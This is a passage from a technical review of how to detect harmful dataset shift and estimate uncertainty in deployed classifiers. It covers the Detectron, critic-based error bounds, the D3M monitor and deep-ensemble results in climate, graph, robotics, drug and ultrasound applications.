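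To find harmful shifts, Ginsberg and colleagues check whether other networks could fit the training data equally well but classify the new inputs differently. If so, the training data don't determine how to classify those inputs. Members of an ordinary ensemble might still happen to agree, so their test, the Detectron, uses new networks trained specifically to disagree.

A new network starts as a copy of the deployed classifier $f$ and trains on the original labelled data with the usual loss. On each new input it trains with a loss that rewards any class except the one $f$ predicts:

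$$-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \ne f(x)} \log p(c \mid x),$$

where $N$ is the number of classes. With $n$ new inputs, this loss has a weight of $1/(n+1)$, so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than classifying one more training example correctly. The program then sets aside the inputs on which the network disagrees with $f$ and trains another network on the rest, up to five times. The test statistic is the share of new inputs on which at least one network disagreed. A variant compares the entropy of the networks' averaged predictions instead.

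A large network can eventually learn to disagree on any small set of inputs, familiar or not. The researchers therefore stop training early and repeat the procedure 100 times on unshifted samples of the same size. The test reports a shift if disagreement on the new inputs exceeds the disagreement in 95% of these runs, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

The next table shows how often (in per cent) each test detected a shift with 10, 20 and 50 new inputs. The heart disease records come from hospitals in different countries.

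| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Classifier trained to tell new inputs from old | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |

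On Camelyon17, accuracy had fallen from 93% to 81%, but with 50 images, disagreement in an ordinary ensemble revealed the shift only 13% of the time. The Detectron needed only ten images. The heart disease comparison is less fair, because the Detectron used boosted decision trees there and the ensembles used small neural networks. The Detectron's advantage is also mainly limited to small samples. On the heart data, the classifier that separates new inputs from old ones caught up at 40 records, and the deep ensemble at 100. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, a 2025 paper, adopts the Detectron because it needs little tuning and does best with fewer than 100 samples.

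All three shifts were harmful, so these results show that the Detectron is sensitive to harmful shifts but not that it avoids flagging harmless ones. The accompanying theorem proves only that enough extra disagreement implies some shift in the inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues define a shift as harmful if there are models that do well on the original data and disagree more on the new data. A shift can meet that definition even if the deployed classifier labels every new input correctly. The test can also miss a harmful shift if the type of model is too simple to represent the true relation between inputs and labels.

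### An upper bound on the error

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, also train a model to disagree, but use it to estimate how bad the error could be. Their "critic" is a linear classifier on top of the deployed network's features or logits. It learns to agree with the network $h$ on unshifted data and to disagree with it on shifted data. The disagreement discrepancy of a critic $h'$ is

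$$\Delta(h,h') = \text{dis}_{\text{shifted}}(h,h') - \text{dis}_{\text{unshifted}}(h,h').$$

If the critic's answers were the true labels, $\Delta$ would be exactly the rise in $h$'s error. The key assumption is that the true labels are no worse for $h$ than the critic is. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{err}_{\text{shifted}} \le \text{err}_{\text{unshifted}} + \Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

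where $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of unshifted and shifted examples used to measure the error and the discrepancy. Suppose the network has a 10% error on unshifted data, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of unshifted and 30% of shifted images. The first two terms give 36%. With 2,000 images of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term adds 7.6 points, for a bound of about 44%.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. "Covered" is the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the predicted error.

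| Method | Average miss, points | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% |
| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Bound, critic on logits | 15.0 | 99% |
| Bound, critic on logits, without the last term | 8.3 | 76% |

An estimate that was too high as often as too low would cover the true error in about half the cases. The two confidence methods covered it in far fewer, so they usually underestimated the error, increasingly so as the true error grew. The bound almost always held but was often loose, partly because some test sets were tiny. For the smallest, which has 68 images, the bound's last term alone exceeds 18 points.

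The word "almost" in the title matters because the key assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. The theorem replaces a claim about unknown labels with a claim about critics, which is easier to judge but still can't be verified without labels. The assumption is doubtful for networks trained to represent shifted and unshifted data similarly, since this training also makes it hard for a critic to treat the two differently. For these networks, the logit version of the bound held in only 75% of cases. The assumption also fails under pure concept shift, where every critic's discrepancy is zero.

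### Monitoring without the training data

Every check with the Detectron or the critic requires the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, a monitor that doesn't need this data after deployment because it trains no new networks then.

D3M uses variational inference in the classifier's last layer, so one network can produce many slightly different predictions. For a batch of $m$ inputs, it draws $K$ sets of labels, finds the share of labels in each set that differ from the classifier's own predictions, and records the highest share. Before deployment, it repeats this on many random batches of unshifted data. After deployment, it raises an alarm if a new batch's value exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded ones. Each check needs only a pass through the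 network and some sampling, so it could run on a small device.

Nguyen and colleagues treat a shift as harmful only if the deployed model performs worse under it. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift and the true labels, D3M detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms on harmless ones. They say the Detectron and the critic method have guarantees only for harmful shifts. They tested D3M on the three datasets used for the Detectron and on a set of hospital records for predicting death within 14 days. They report few false alarms under harmless shifts and detection rates competitive with those of earlier methods.

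Sampling only the last layer gives little variety, so most samples agree with the classifier. To get more disagreement, the program rescales the probabilities with a temperature and draws each label at random from them instead of taking the most likely class. The statistic therefore rises whenever the classifier becomes less certain, even if the sampled last layers all prefer the same class. Like the disagreement rate that Kirsch and Gal analysed, it measures overall uncertainty, so D3M could still miss a shift that makes the classifier wrong but leaves it confident.

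## Reports from scientific and engineering applications

Most of the tests so far used image classifiers, and their results do not always hold in other fields. In El Niño forecasting, disagreement between ensemble members rose as warming made the forecasts worse, but there was almost no disagreement between members in graph neural networks. In a simulated fleet of survey boats, the ensemble became more confident as its errors grew.

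### El Niño in a warming climate

El Niño and La Niña are warm and cold phases of the tropical Pacific that affect weather around the world. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, Devin McAfee and Elizabeth Barnes trained networks to forecast them in one climate model's simulations of the years 1850 to 2100. Because the data were simulated, they could check a forecast for 2090 against a known outcome.

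Each network was a ResNet-18 that took three months of maps of sea-surface temperature, upper-ocean heat and wind stress, and predicted one of four classes, from La Niña to El Niño, for each of the next 24 months. The classes are equally common, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The researchers used 20 simulations for training and 25 others for testing. They built three ensembles of 100 networks each, one trained on data up to 1949, one up to 2024 and one up to 2098. They subtracted the average of all the simulations from each month's data, which removes most of the general warming. The remaining shift is in how strongly temperature, heat and wind vary around that average.

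From about 2040, the members disagreed more and their average NLL worsened. Both changes were clearly larger in the two ensembles trained without data from the later decades, which suggests that unfamiliar data caused much of the change. The ensembles' advantage over their average member also grew in Brier score, as it must when disagreement grows, and in NLL.

The members' average entropy, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, was a poor guide to forecast quality. It rose with lead time up to about six months but fell slightly beyond ten months, even though the forecasts kept getting worse.

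This may be compatible with the finding by Abe and colleagues that shift adds almost no disagreement once the members' own uncertainty is held fixed, although the two seem to conflict. At long range, members give all four classes similar probabilities and so can't differ much, and even a slight rise in confidence lets them disagree more. At short range, entropy and disagreement normally rise together. McAfee and Barnes did not compare inputs with equal entropy, so unfamiliarity itself may or may not have added to the disagreement.

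Disagreement also did not indicate which forecasts would deteriorate most. It rose by similar amounts for all starting conditions, but forecasts that started from La Niña conditions deteriorated more than the others.

### Graph networks that agree too much

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as road junctions or the atoms of a molecule. Most graph neural networks use message passing, in which each layer updates a node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested five-member ensembles of such networks on eight datasets. They measured the gain by how much more likelihood the ensemble gives the true answer, $\exp(\text{NLL}_{\text{single}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{ens}})$. The gains below follow from their average scores on six of the datasets:

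| Dataset | Task | NLL, single | NLL, ensemble | Likelihood gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Classify nodes | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0% |
| Tolokers2 | Classify nodes | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4% |
| MolHIV | Classify molecules | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3% |
| Artnetviews | Predict a number per node | 0.993 | 0.958 | 4% |
| Chameleon | Predict a number per node | 0.868 | 0.749 | 13% |
| QM9, 5% sample | Predict a molecular property | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3% |

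The researchers compare these figures with gains of about 20% in well-known image experiments. This comparison is unfair for MolHIV, because the single network's NLL is so low that even perfect predictions would gain only 12%. CiteSeer had plenty of room for improvement, but the ensemble gained nothing there.

On Artnetviews and QM9, most of the gain came from a better average prediction. Replacing the ensemble's variance with that of one random member hardly changed the NLL.

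The worst result came from estimating traffic speeds on a road network. The ensemble had an NLL of 2.39 and the single network 2.51, while a constant prediction with a fixed variance had 1.37. A Bayesian graph network reached 1.32 and a Gaussian process 0.98.

Vieira and colleagues created a shift by ranking nodes by how densely their neighbours link to one another, then training on nodes with low values and testing on those with the highest. On Artnetviews, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, yet its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%. On Tolokers2, the gain stayed below 1%.

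Their explanation is that message passing gives neighbouring nodes similar predictions. One can measure how much predictions $z_i$ vary across a graph by the Dirichlet energy,

$$\mathcal E(z) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} (z_i - z_j)^2 .$$

Suppose that every member fits the labelled nodes exactly and that the members' average energy is at most $\rho$. This average is the energy of the mean prediction plus the average energy of the members' deviations from it. The mean prediction also fits the labels, so it uses at least $\mathcal E_{\min}$, the lowest energy any such fit can have. That leaves at most $\rho - \mathcal E_{\min}$ for the deviations. Since the deviations are zero at the labelled nodes and change little along each edge, they cannot become large nearby. The members' variance, summed over all nodes, therefore satisfies

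$$V \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones.

The proof is sound, but the limit is tight only if $\rho$ is small, and message passing tends to make it small but doesn't guarantee it. The results on Chameleon fit the explanation, because its linked nodes often have different values, so predictions there need more energy, and it had the largest gain in the table. But the theorem covers only predictions for nodes, and the ensemble members' predictions for whole molecules were also very similar. The theorem also doesn't explain why the Bayesian network did better than the ensemble on the road data.

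### Boats that choose their own data

*Better Calibrated, Better Planned* (Casado-Pérez, Popović and colleagues, 2026) simulated four boats mapping an oil spill. At each step a network reconstructs the whole spill from the readings so far, with an uncertainty for every cell of the map. A planner sends the boats towards uncertain places, and their new readings become part of the network's next input.

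Guiding a fleet by a neural network's uncertainty creates dataset shift. The networks were trained on readings from random paths, of which a median of 22% lay on oil. Uncertainty was typically highest on the spill, so fleets guided this way took 49% to 82% of their readings there.

The main alternative to the five-member ensemble was evidential deep learning. It trains one network to output four numbers per cell, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. A single pass through the network gives the prediction $\gamma$, the aleatoric variance $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ and the epistemic variance $\beta/(\nu(\alpha-1))$.

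The table compares data from random paths with data from missions guided by a planner that looks several moves ahead. Error is the root mean squared error on unvisited cells. Variance error is the average gap between predicted variance and squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Error, random paths | Error, guided | Variance error, random paths | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.036 | 0.020 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
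| Deep ensemble | 0.084 | 0.135 | 8.1 | 71.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.100 | 0.067 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Gaussian process | 0.118 | 0.054 | 11.3 | 5.3 |

Only the ensemble got worse as more readings came in. Its error was lowest after a fifth of the mission and then rose, while its uncertainty fell. The ensemble did worst with this planner, but its variance error was the highest with each of the five planners.

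To find the cause, the researchers sampled a different spill at the same cells that the ensemble's fleet had visited. The share of readings on oil fell from 56% to 41%, and the ensemble's excess error over the evidential network fell from 0.116 to 0.064. On random paths the excess was 0.048. So concentrated sampling caused nearly half of the gap, and much of the rest was present even on random paths.

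The ensemble's errors came mainly from how it reconstructed the spill, not from the routes it chose. The evidential network reconstructed the spill with an error of only 0.020 from the readings the ensemble's fleet collected, while the ensemble did almost as badly on readings chosen by the evidential network as on its own. The ensemble's uncertainty still ranked cells fairly well, and these planners use only that ranking. Its guidance was clearly worse only with two planners that choose one move at a time by uncertainty, where the data collected under its guidance led to errors 24% and 36% higher.

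The comparison is weaker evidence about ensembling in general than it seems. All the neural methods used the same basic architecture, so the ensemble's much larger error on ordinary data suggests its members were poorly trained. Their Gaussian loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so a network can reduce the penalty for a bad prediction by predicting a large variance. Training on readings concentrated on oil might also have removed much of the shift.

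Evidential learning had no such clear lead in *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning* (Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with eight-member ensembles on a property of small molecules. Both methods were underconfident, with calibration errors of 0.25 and 0.27. Recalibration on held-out molecules reduced the errors to 0.00 and 0.01. The evidential network also attributed most of its uncertainty to noise in the data, although the property values came from a deterministic calculation.

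### New drug candidates and a new ultrasound dataset

Drug companies face dataset shift when their chemists move to a new family of compounds. In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues (2025) studied 15 laboratory tests at AstraZeneca, with 5,082 to 92,161 compounds each. They split the results by date into five periods, trained models on the first three, validated them on the fourth and evaluated them on the fifth. The shifts in chemical structure and in the share of successful compounds were largest for the seven tests that measured activity against a particular biological target. The other eight tests measured general properties such as solubility.

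The 25-member ensembles were nearly always among the best methods on the target tests, but a single network often matched them. It did so on six of seven tests by AUC, four by NLL and five by calibration error. Either the ensemble or a Bayesian network was best on seven of the eight general tests.

In the published AUCs, ensembling still helped under large shifts. The ensemble's average gain was 0.8 points on the target tests and 0.5 on the general ones. But a gain of the same size was harder to detect on the target tests, because single networks varied almost three times as much between runs. On the smallest dataset, averaging cut the standard deviation between runs from 6.5 points to 0.6, which is useful to a company that will train its model only once.

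In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) calibrated a five-member ensemble on one set of images and applied it unchanged to images from a new site. AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.787, and ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190. The share of malignant images was 38% in the second set and 71% in the first, so probabilities calibrated on the first would tend to overstate the risk in the second. The system referred images to a radiologist when members disagreed or the probability was intermediate. Referrals rose from 31% to 84%, which was cautious but meant that radiologists had to read most of the images. These figures describe only the ensemble, so they do not show what averaging contributed.

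Disagreement may estimate uncertainty better when combined with other information. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Molecular Machine Learning for Property Predictions under Data Shifts*, Parrondo, Lanini and Rodriguez Perez (2026) got better uncertainty estimates by combining the variance of predictions with a molecule's chemical distance from the training data.

### Why the cases differ

| Case | What shifted | Single networks | Disagreement or uncertainty under shift |
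|---|---|---|---|
| El Niño | Variability of ocean and wind | Well calibrated on familiar data | Disagreement rose |
| Graphs | Links around the test nodes | Useful predictions, uneven calibration | Likelihood gain stayed small |
| Oil spills | Where the boats took readings | Probably poor | Uncertainty fell as error rose |
| Drug tests | Chemical families and success rates | Unstable between runs on some tests | Not compared directly |

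The size of the shift does not predict how much an ensemble helps. Accuracy fell sharply on the shifted graphs, but the ensemble gained little because its members made nearly the same predictions. Averaging helped more where errors depended on the seed, as in the smallest drug dataset. For the oil spills, the members probably shared a weakness that came from their loss and training paths, and a sixth network trained the same way would probably have shared it too.

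The available remedies also depend on the source of the shift. An engineer can simulate the boats' planner and add the readings it would select to the training data, but nobody can collect observations from a future climate.

### Small tests and selective publication

The method that does best in a single test can easily be the wrong choice. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, compared 11 methods on 22 drug-property datasets. The test molecules came from clusters of similar molecules not used in training. They repeated the comparison with ten ways of dividing the molecules, five folds and five seeds. Ten-member deep ensembles had an average rank of 4.2 on the main performance measure, against 8.7 for single networks. An ensemble of dropout networks had the best average rank, 2.7, while a decision-tree method came first on the most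 datasets.

Experiments with only one fold and one seed had the same overall winner as the full experiment just 37% of the time on the main measure and 20% on the Brier score. Researchers who try several splits and publish the most favourable one could make many methods look best. Deep ensembles often serve as the baseline in papers that propose another method, as in the oil spill study, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Casado-Pérez and colleagues did give each neural method the same number of tuning trials. Failed applications of ensembles may also go unpublished, which would bias the record in favour of ensembles.

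Small ensembles also underestimate the variance between members. With five members, the measured variance is on average only 80% of the variance over all possible seeds. This effect is too small to explain why the graph networks nearly agreed, and ten members gave almost the same results there. Noise on individual inputs is a larger problem. If members' predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, the standard error of the measured variance is about 71% of the true variance with five members and 14% with 100. The El Niño forecasts stopped improving at 10 to 20 members, but an alarm that depends on disagreement about a single case may need more.
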